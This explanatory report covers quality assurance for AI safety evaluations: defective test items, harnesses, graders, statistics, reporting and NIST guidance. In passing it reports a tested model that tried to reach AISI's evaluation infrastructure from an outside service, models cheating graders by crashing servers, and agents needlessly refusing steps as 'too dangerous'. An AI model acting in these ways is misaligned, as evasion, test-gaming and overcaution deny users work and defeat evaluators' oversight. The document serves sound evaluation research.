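# Quality assurance for the data, code and documents behind AI safety evaluations

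## What a safety evaluation consists of and what can go wrong in it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or is inclined to. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and independent organisations and government institutes run their own. The results bear on whether a company releases the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

People write the questions in such a test, program the software that runs it, calculate the statistics and draft the report, and they can make mistakes in any of these steps. A *defect* is an error in an item, program, analysis or document that can make a result or statement wrong. *Quality assurance* means planned, recorded activities that give grounds for trusting that a product meets its requirements. Factories and nuclear plants have practised it for decades, but it is newer in AI testing. In January 2026,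 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for comments on a draft testing guide. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### From a test item to a decision

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one dangerous-capability test. It measured how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack,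 which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

A single defect anywhere between that exercise and a decision about the model could change the decision. The defects below are imagined for this test, but most of them closely resemble real ones.

A *test item* is one question or task, and its *reference answer* is the answer, solution or label used to judge the model's output. In AISI's smaller hacking exercises, the reference answer is a "flag", a string of characters hidden in the target system. If the person recording the flag mistypes it, a model that breaks in and submits the right string is marked as failing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test for agents, which are models that pursue a goal by using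 tools in repeated steps. On average, the 13 models could be relied on to complete 20.8% of the tasks five times out of five. The average was 40.0% on the sound tasks alone, which implies only about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Such faults can't be seen in the overall average, only in the results for each task, when nearly every model fails the same one.

The *environment* is the computer system, files and tools in which an agent attempts a task, here the simulated network. If one machine in it does not start, a step may become impossible and every attempt will end there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a cyber task that no model could solve because someone had accidentally misconfigured it. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure and set off a security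 alert. A table of scores would not distinguish that attempt from any other failure.

The *harness* is the software around the environment that presents items to the model, runs it and collects its outputs. It also determines when an attempt stops. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. If an engineer mistakenly set the limit to 10 million, the model would probably complete fewer steps, perhaps never all 32, and its average would look like that of a weaker model. Missing tools have a similar effect. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers at the AI lab Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default set-up lacked.

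The *grader* is the program, person or model that scores an output; a language model in this role is an *LLM judge*. Comparing two flags is easy, but establishing which of 32 steps an attempt completed is harder, and a grader that checks for the wrong sign of success will count the wrong things. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, described a search of the agency's old evaluation records for successes that models had obtained by cheating. One internal set of tasks asked models to exploit a specific known vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of the records, the model instead crashed the server with a denial-of-service attack, and the grader passed it. This defect raises the score directly, but the inflated score looks no different from a correct one.

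Those cases were recoverable because of the *log*, the full record of a run, with its inputs, outputs, actions and settings. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers ran an agent on each challenge ten times, and it scored unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring logs, they found that the agent had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. An agent that refuses a step may still be able to do it, and someone who finds a way round the refusal can use that ability. If the harness had saved only passes and failures, the score would have been the same, and the researchers could not have found out why it was low.

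The next step is the *statistical analysis*. Three successes in ten attempts is an observed rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Suppose AISI had run only three attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A careless analyst who saw that score of zero would have written that the model cannot take over the network. The count would be correct, but only the confidence interval, which would reach up to about 71%, would show that the conclusion was unjustified. Many evaluators report no interval. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring method) and found that they typically give point estimates without one.

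Evaluators must also describe the result in words, and the description can be wrong even when the score is correct. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. Without the words "weakly defended", its claim would have been unsupported. Reports can also contain simpler errors, such as wrong labels. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. *Late correction* means finding and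 repairing defects after people have published or used the results.

The last step is the decision. In the same system card, Anthropic treated the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model did not cross the next threshold, which concerns novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". When a model is this close to a threshold, a modest error in one of the underlying tests could change the decision. The people deciding can also make mistakes that checking the score would not reveal, such as relying on a sound score for an earlier version of the model than the one about to be released.

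### Risk reports, safety cases and licensing

In a *risk report*, a developer states how much risk its models pose and gives the evidence for that judgment. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers each threat separately. In the sabotage section, for example, the company makes numbered claims about its models and lists findings from its tests beneath them.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence, so a reader can see which conclusions lose support if a test turns out to be faulty.

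*Licensing* is a legal regime that forbids an activity until a regulator has accepted the applicant's evidence. Nuclear power stations and new medicines need such approval, and their regulators set rules for how applicants assure the quality of their evidence. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so the regulator refuses approval if the evidence is poor.

### Verification, validation and inspection

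*Verification* is checking that something matches its specification. *Validation* is checking that a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can pass one check and fail the other.

An evaluation can run exactly as its builders intended and still provide little evidence about the ability it was meant to measure. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, and AISI warned that the failure does not necessarily show weakness in attacking the industrial part.

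The denial-of-service successes are another example. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented. A grader that accepts a crashed server may match its specification exactly. In that case, the specification is wrong, and verification alone will not find the problem.

Validation also covers whether test results carry over to the world outside the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on τ-Bench Airline. But when Kirgis and colleagues looked only at the tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yu and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety benchmarks in general, that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

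Both kinds of check can wait until the report is finished, but at that stage they mainly find defects visible in the report itself, such as a wrong label or a sum that does not add up. A mistyped flag or a token limit missing a zero does not show there, so quality assurance starts earlier. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they run anything. It then recommends starting with small runs on part of the data and confirming that the software is recording logs before the full run. These steps do not guarantee a correct score, but they place checks where defects are still visible and easy to fix.

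### Accuracy and defensibility

A statement in a safety report is *accurate* if it is true and *defensible* if an outsider can confirm it from the records. People tend to overlook the difference, but a hostile reader will quickly find the statements that are one and not the other.

One section of the February 2026 risk report, for example, reached a conclusion that was probably right, but the report alone didn't give readers sufficient grounds for believing it. The section covered whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed that the risk of a catastrophe by this route was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". METR's own confidence drew partly on later evidence,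 including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

An evaluation can also pass an audit and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose an evaluator tests a model through a cloud provider, records everything and reports that the model failed all ten attempts at an attack. An outsider checks the records, finds no mistake and confirms that the model lacks the ability. But the provider had been running a degraded copy, and the intact model can carry out the attack. The International Network lists degraded copies among common problems and describes them as hard to detect from overall results.

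Defensibility depends on *traceability*, the ability to follow a statement back to the exact data, code and run that support it. To make this possible, the International Network recommends that evaluators record the model version, the provider, the settings and the identifier of the exact code they ran. Defensibility also depends on *independent review*, which is checking by people who did not do the work and do not answer to those who did. In practice, some reviewers are more independent than others. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

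### Why the direction of an error matters

In a test of dangerous capability, a defect that lowers the score makes the model look safer than it is. Kirgis and colleagues list several defects that lowered scores. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and overly strict limits on numerical answers in another benchmark, CORE-Bench, led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that truly completes 55% would score 46% if a defect lowered its score by 16% of the true value, and the developer would release it without the safeguards.

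Defects can also raise the score. If a model finds the answers online and the grader counts them as successes, a developer or government may restrict the model even though it cannot do what it appears to do. Users then lose a useful tool, and people take the next alarming result less seriously.

The two readings can differ enormously. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

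When a test measures good behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a defect hides danger if it raises the score rather than lowers it. An evaluator who finds a bug therefore has to work out which way it changes the score before saying what it means for safety.

Evaluators also need to look both for errors that raise scores and for errors that lower them, because a search for one kind can easily miss the other. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, to make sure that cheating has not inflated them. Refusals and broken tools, which can lower scores, need a separate search, and people have little reason to start one when they like the result. Dubois and colleagues found the refusals in their Cybench runs because the score was lower than they expected, and the same score would have looked right to them if they had expected a weak model.

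## Setting the quality requirements before an evaluation is built

The simplest way to avoid checking only the unwelcome scores is to decide, before anyone knows the result, how accurate the test must be and which checks it must pass.

A developer might plan to add safeguards to any model that can complete at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Before anyone writes a task, the developer needs a short document that states the decision, the property being measured, the threshold, the acceptable error, who checks what, and which records they keep.

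### What the requirements contain

The requirements document starts with the decision that the evaluation will inform, because the other requirements depend on it. For example, if the document states that a release committee will use the score to decide whether version 3 of the model needs extra safeguards, the people building the test can work out which errors matter. A statement such as "We will test hacking ability" is not enough, because it names only an activity.

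The next step is to define the property being measured. Evaluators should also acknowledge what they leave out and measure component skills separately, according to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. For example, "hacking ability" might mean finding unknown flaws, exploiting known ones or moving through a network unnoticed, and a model can be good at one of these and poor at the rest.

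The developer must also decide whether "60%" refers to these particular tasks or to hacking tasks of this kind in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, distinguishes the two in AI 800-3, a publication on statistics. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. A decision about safeguards nearly always concerns the wider population, for which the uncertainty is larger.

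The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, examined whether language models that recommend houses steer buyers by race. It concluded in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the highest-stakes decisions are what to measure and why, since even a well-executed test can miss the harm that matters most.

A threshold needs a rule for calculating the score as well as a number. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at every task. If the developer averages all attempts, the model scores 30%. If a task counts as completed when any of five attempts succeeds, the model scores about 83%, because it fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. Both rules are legitimate, but the model would exceed a 50% threshold only under the second.

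The document then lists who will do the checks. The person who wrote a task can easily miss ambiguities in its instructions, so someone else should try to solve it from the instructions alone. If an LLM judge does the grading, the International Network recommends comparing its grades with human ones on a representative sample. The developer should name the people who will grade that sample and say how much disagreement is acceptable. The developer should also plan for the judge model becoming unavailable, because NFHA found that a provider can retire it and break the whole evaluation.

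The guide recommends that evaluators keep the judge's logs along with those of the tested model, label each run as debugging, development or final, and note which settings they tried and discarded. Without the run labels, an outsider can't tell whether the published run was the only one or the best of several. The guide also recommends numbering the versions of the test, so that a bug fix turns v1.0.0 into v1.0.1 and a redesign turns it into v2.0.0.

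### How many broken items a test can tolerate

Tolerable error takes some arithmetic. Suppose a test has N items and a share b of them is broken, so that bN items are broken and (1 − b)N are sound. A model passes a share c of the sound items and a share a of the broken ones. It therefore passes (1 − b)Nc + bNa items in all, and dividing by N gives

observed score = (1 − b)c + ba

Suppose 30% of the items are broken (b = 0.30), and the model passes 80% of the sound items (c = 0.80) and 5% of the broken ones (a = 0.05). Its score is then 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.575, or 57.5%. The hypothetical developer would release this model without safeguards, although it completes 80% of the tasks that work. The 30% figure is not unrealistically high, since Kirgis and colleagues reported faults in half the tasks of τ-Bench Airline.

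The same formula equals c − b(c − a), so the error is b(c − a), or 22.5 percentage points here. A weak model that passes 10% of the sound items would lose only 1.5 points. Broken items of this sort therefore most lower the scores of the most capable models, which are the models it is most important for a safety test to identify.

To find the largest tolerable b, require that the observed score stay at or above the threshold T and solve for b:

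b ≤ (c − T) / (c − a)

With c = 0.80, T = 0.60 and a = 0.05, the limit is 0.20 / 0.75, or 26.7%. In a test of 100 tasks, the model would score 60.5% if 26 were broken and below 60% if 27 were.

Nobody knows c in advance, so the developer has to choose the weakest model that the test must catch. The limit tightens quickly as that model gets closer to the threshold.

| Pass rate on sound items (c) | Largest tolerable share of broken items (T = 60%, a = 5%) |
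|---|---|
| 80% | 26.7% |
| 70% | 15.4% |
| 65% | 8.3% |
| 62% | 3.5% |

The same margin must also cover chance variation in the score. Suppose the developer wants to catch a model that passes 65% of sound tasks, 5 points above the threshold. With 1,000 tasks, chance will lower the score by more than about 2.5 points only one time in twenty. That leaves 2.5 points for defects, so b can be at most 0.025 / 0.60, or about 4%. With 100 tasks, the same one-in-twenty allowance for chance is almost 8 points, more than the whole margin. The developer would then have to write more tasks or admit that the test can catch only stronger models.

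Defects can also raise a score. If a faulty grader passes every answer to 30% of the tasks, a equals 1, and a model that completes half the sound tasks scores 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30, or 65%. The two kinds of defect can also cancel out. If 10% of the tasks are impossible and another 10% pass every answer, the same model scores 50%, which is correct even though a fifth of the tasks are broken. Repairing only the impossible tasks would then raise the score to 55%, which is too high.

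The formula's weakness is that it treats broken items as no harder, once repaired, than sound ones. Long tasks with many parts probably break more often and are probably harder too. If so, c overstates what the model would score on a fully repaired test, and deleting the broken items instead of repairing them makes the test easier.

The allowance for broken items also depends on the property being measured. A share that is harmless for average accuracy may be too high for calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its rate of success. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of the reliability and accuracy of 14 models. The researchers found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench did particular damage to measurements of calibration. An agent that confidently gives the right answer and is marked wrong looks overconfident.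 When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

### Matching the checking to the consequences

Expert checking is slow, and some scores need more of it than others. An aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure would be. Researchers at Princeton University suggest using reliability thresholds in a similar way to inform decisions about deploying AI. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

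NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST for stricter standards in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice, including human review alongside automated tests. NFHA had seen the need for human review in its own housing evaluation, where people who audited the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

The imaginary developer might accept spot checks for a score that engineers use to compare weekly versions of a model. For the score that determines whether it releases a model without safeguards, it would want someone to solve every task independently.

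The distance between the score and the threshold matters as well. Suppose a model scores 10% and broken tasks always fail. 83% of the tasks would have to be broken for its pass rate on sound tasks to reach the 60% threshold, and anyone who checked twenty at random would notice. If the model scores 57%, only 5% of the tasks would have to be broken, and a random check of twenty would find none of them about 36% of the time. Nobody knows the score beforehand, so the requirement has to be conditional. If the score falls within ten points of the threshold on either side, two people recheck every task before the committee meets. The rule has to cover both sides because otherwise the developer will recheck only the results it dislikes.

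McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, offer a way to divide effort among possible defects. Their system, BenchRisk, treats the failure of a benchmark as a risk to be managed. They collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 measures against them, from the documentation of 26 benchmarks. The risk of each failure is its severity multiplied by its likelihood. Severity is between 0 and 1, and likelihood starts at 1, on the assumption that the failure will happen unless somebody prevents it.

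One of the 57 failures is that model developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, and so tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8. If the benchmark's owners restrict these runs, the likelihood falls by 70%, from 1 to 0.3, and the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24. A second measure would reduce the remaining risk. These numbers are expert judgments rather than observed frequencies, so they are more useful for deciding which failure to tackle first than for judging how safe a benchmark is.

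### Preregistration and separate sets of items

*Preregistration* means fixing the aims and methods of a study before collecting the data. For AI evaluations, the International Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before the evaluators start setting up the model they will test. The developer would leave blanks for the numbers in the draft report and write one conclusion for a score above 60% and another for a score of 60% or below.

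Scoring rules belong in the plan too. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on whether successes obtained by cheating counted. Choosing a rule beforehand removes the suspicion that someone picked it for the result it gave, though it may still be the wrong rule.

A plan cannot anticipate every defect, and evaluators should not leave a broken task in place just to follow the plan. They can name in advance who may approve a repair, keep the old version of the task, and report the score with and without the repair. The guide similarly asks evaluators who adjust their procedure to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

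Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to find out what a model can do at its best. Adjusting them on the same items that supply the final score can inflate that score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model's true pass rate is 60% with every prompt. If the results varied independently, the highest score would be about 73% on average, through luck alone. The real effect would be smaller because the evaluator tries every prompt on the same tasks, but it would still raise the score.

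The guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field and recommends three sets with no items in common:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading the model's responses
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only

These proportions are a rule of thumb, and according to the guide, the absolute size of a set is usually what matters. They can work poorly for safety tests, which are often small. A quarter of Cybench's 40 hacking challenges is 10, and a score of 60% on 10 items has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark with 600 questions. A quarter of those is 150, which reduces the margin to about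 8 points, compared with 4 for the full set. An evaluator with few items may do better to tune on a different test and save those items for the final score.

Separation inside the evaluator's office does not help if the model's developer has already trained on the test items. DualChem's data is private for that reason. NIST began a programme in July 2026 that goes further. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts can submit datasets and developers can submit models. NIST then tests the models on data that it keeps out of their training, according to the same article.

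The people who tune the prompts must not look at the evaluation set, but somebody has to check every item in it, or broken items will count toward the final score. The requirements should therefore assign prompt tuning and item checking to different people.

### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

The most detailed American guidance on these matters is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI invited comments on the draft in January. The guidance is voluntary, and CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. Its three parts cover objectives and benchmark choice, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

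*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, in the first part of the draft, CAISI asks evaluators to document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should also state whether each benchmark they choose measures the property directly or is only a proxy for it. In CAISI's view, automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time.

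The second part covers designing the procedure, tracking results and debugging. CAISI wants procedures that allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and control costs. It highlights internet access as an especially consequential choice, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. In the third part, CAISI recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making only claims that the test supports. It also describes releasing transcripts, which are records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

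Commenters mostly wanted more from the draft. Researchers at Princeton University objected that it concentrates on capability. In more than 500 benchmark runs, they had found that accuracy rose steadily in models released from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective and repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

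NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-2. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network's guide, which builds on the document, still linked to the initial draft in July. In August NIST released a related draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it opened comments, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

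The International Network's guide is final but narrower. It covers existing automated tests and leaves out how to build new ones or interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to other sources, including the Agentic Benchmark Checklist paper.

### Whether a checklist can certify substance

One objection to this guidance is that an evaluator can follow all of it and still produce a bad test. Two attempts to score benchmarks against lists of good practice provide some evidence on this.

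*BetterBench*, published by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues in 2024, graded 24 benchmarks on 46 practices. The practices came from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Each benchmark received 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each practice. The average was 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation. Fourteen benchmarks came with neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results. A reviewer can find these deficiencies without being an expert in the benchmark's subject.

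Reuel and colleagues acknowledge much of the objection and promise only "minimum quality assurance". Because every practice has equal weight, developers could raise a benchmark's score by doing the easy things, such as listing a contact person. The score also doesn't cover whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, which specialists in each field would have to judge.

BenchRisk was meant to be closer to real decisions. McGregor and colleagues used it to assess 26 benchmarks and found significant risk in all of them. Sixteen had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly to cover it properly. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that shares at least one author with BenchRisk, had the highest average score, 74 out of 100.

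McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between benchmarks' scores in BetterBench and BenchRisk, which suggests that the two lists do not both measure quality in general. GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, scored twice as high as the general-knowledge test MMLU in BetterBench, 11.0 against 5.5, but they were almost level in BenchRisk, at 43 and 40. The lists can disagree and both still be useful, because their aims partly conflict. Benchmark developers earn credit in BetterBench for making their data accessible, which helps other researchers check it, and in BenchRisk for withholding it, which stops model developers from training on it. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a benchmark follows best practice unless they know whose list it follows and for what purpose.

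BenchRisk's scores also depend partly on who assigns them. When five reviewers separately applied its 196 measures to one benchmark, all five agreed on 117. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark developers to score their own work in future and will not require evidence for the answers. They argue that developers know their benchmarks best, which is true, but a hostile reader will not accept a self-assessment without evidence.

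The most informative test would be to count the actual defects in high-scoring and low-scoring benchmarks. In the closest study so far, McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly models overtook humans on seven benchmarks with different longevity scores, but they say that seven is far too few. For now, the objection holds against using checklists as certificates, but they are still useful as reminders, since so many benchmarks lacked something as basic as a measure of uncertainty.

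The wording of a requirement greatly affects how easily a developer can fake compliance. A developer can satisfy "experts reviewed the tasks" with one meeting. The requirement "two people who had not seen the reference answer solved each task, and their solutions and disagreements are on file" is harder to fake, because an outsider can open the file and try a few of the tasks.

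## Checking test items and reference answers

One question in the general-knowledge test MMLU asks what makes a statistical model "parsimonious". The term means that the model explains the data with as few variables as possible, but the reference answer is that it includes too many, so a language model that knows the term loses a point. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists this question among the faulty items found in nine benchmarks.

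Even a few invalid questions can change the order of models that score close together. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after other researchers revised them.

An evaluator can ask experts to review the items, look for odd patterns in the answers of many models, or have an AI agent inspect the files behind each item. These methods differ greatly in cost, and each misses defects that another would catch.

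### Expert review

In the most demanding form of expert review, two people solve the item from its instructions alone, without seeing the reference answer, and a third settles any disagreement. In a less demanding form, one person reads the item alongside the reference answer and judges whether the answer is right. This is riskier because a plausible answer is easy to accept once the reviewer has seen it.

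Reviewers need to know the subject and sometimes the culture. For the nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues had two licensed medical professionals check the medical questions and a native speaker check a set of Thai exams. In one Thai question, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. The reference answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The Thai reviewer judged that running by the quickest route was morally better, and that the exam writers had chosen their answer on cultural grounds. In another question, scanning software had misread a Thai seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

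Checking test items and reference answers is slow. MMLU has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. If two people each spent ten minutes on every question, they would need about 4,700 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

Expert reviewers also miss defects. ScienceAgentBench is a set of 102 data-analysis tasks for AI agents. Its creators and nine subject experts reviewed the tasks in several rounds, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 defects that the creators later confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script looks for a drug's ordinary name. The instructions and the script each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the problem.

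Tu and colleagues blame "solution fixation", in which people who know one way of solving a task stop noticing what its instructions leave out. A reviewer who has read the reference solution can miss these omissions for the same reason.

### Screening the answers of many models

Statistical screening can start without an expert, using only a table of which models passed which items. Suppose 20 models take a test. On a sound item, nine of the ten strongest models and four of the ten weakest might pass. If the reference answer is wrong, only two of the strongest and five of the weakest might pass, because the strong models agree on the right answer, which is marked wrong, while the weak ones guess. An item that strong models fail more often than weak ones is therefore worth rechecking.

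The method rests on an assumption that most people make without noticing when they report an average score. If the average contains everything the test can reveal about a model, then the test measures a single underlying ability. Truong and colleagues show that the chance of passing an item must then follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A model passes half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower.

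Under this formula, the chance of passing rises with the same θ on every item. Models that pass one item therefore tend to pass the others, so the correlation between any two items can't be negative. In real data, a negative correlation can occur by chance, because an item is faulty, or because the assumption of a single θ is wrong.

Truong and colleagues turned this into three statistics for each item. The item-total correlation measures whether models that pass the item also have high total scores. The scalability coefficient compares the sum of the item's covariances with the other items to what chance would produce. The average tetrachoric correlation treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous quantity above or below a cut-off and estimates how strongly the hidden quantities of two items are correlated. The three statistics flagged partly different items on GSM8K, and none found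 every question that earlier reviewers had marked as invalid.

For each of the nine benchmarks, the researchers ranked the items by tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious to a reviewer. In the best case, the reviewer confirmed a fault in 42 of the 50 (84%). The paper gives this figure as "up to 84%", but *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), presents it as the result across all nine benchmarks. The figure also covers only the top 50 items, so it doesn't measure how many faulty items were further down the list.

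One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 5,693 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. One prompt, meant to draw out negative stereotypes, asks in heavy slang for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, but some models wrote stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the slang. In another item, the grader accepted any answer that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it contained. A developer could have read either result as evidence of good behaviour.

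The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions. Collecting the answers is harder, since Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even AIR-Bench had answers from only 41 models. A government institute that has just written a private test and run it on five models can't screen its questions this way.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, screening also can't distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one if every model fails both. Scores on such a task don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. An example is the misconfigured cyber task that AISI found no model could solve.

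A safety test can also violate the assumption that its items measure a single ability, even when every item is sound. Suppose half the items are harmful requests that a model should refuse and half are harmless requests that sound alarming. Very cautious models will do well on the first half and badly on the second, so the correlations between the halves will be negative and the screen may flag good items. Evaluators can reduce this problem by screening each half separately, but this leaves fewer items to compare.

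### Audits by AI agents

An AI agent can inspect a test before any model has taken it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such audit so far. In May 2026, its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from the launch reports of five recent models and from the papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference.

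The first agent downloads a benchmark and lists each task with its instructions, reference answer, files and scoring code. A second agent opens those files and compares them. It judges how serious a problem is by estimating whether most of five competent developers, given only the instructions, would produce a solution that the tests accept. A task that is hard but clear has no issue. A minor issue is a gap that a developer could fill with some work, and a major issue is one that expertise could not overcome. The second agent must cite the file that supports each finding and suggest a fix.

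One major issue was in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In one task, the agent had to install an old version of Windows in an emulator and let other programs send it keystrokes. There are many ways to do this, but the test checked for the connection at only one file path, which the instructions did not mention. Another major issue was in the reference answer to a question about a painting of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico. He made it for a convent, but according to the reference answer it was for a royal palace.

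The auditor reported major issues in 25.7% of all tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Major issues were least common in mathematics (13.2% of tasks) and most common in safety and alignment (42.2%). About 51% of the issues in the safety benchmarks concerned evaluation, a category that includes both wrong reference answers and faulty scoring. Wang and colleagues attribute the evaluation issues mainly to complicated grading, such as the use of unreliable LLM judges, which evaluators have to validate separately.

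### What the 42.2% means

A program flagged those tasks, and nobody checked most of them. Estimating how many are faulty requires the auditor's *precision*, the share of its findings that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of real defects that it finds.

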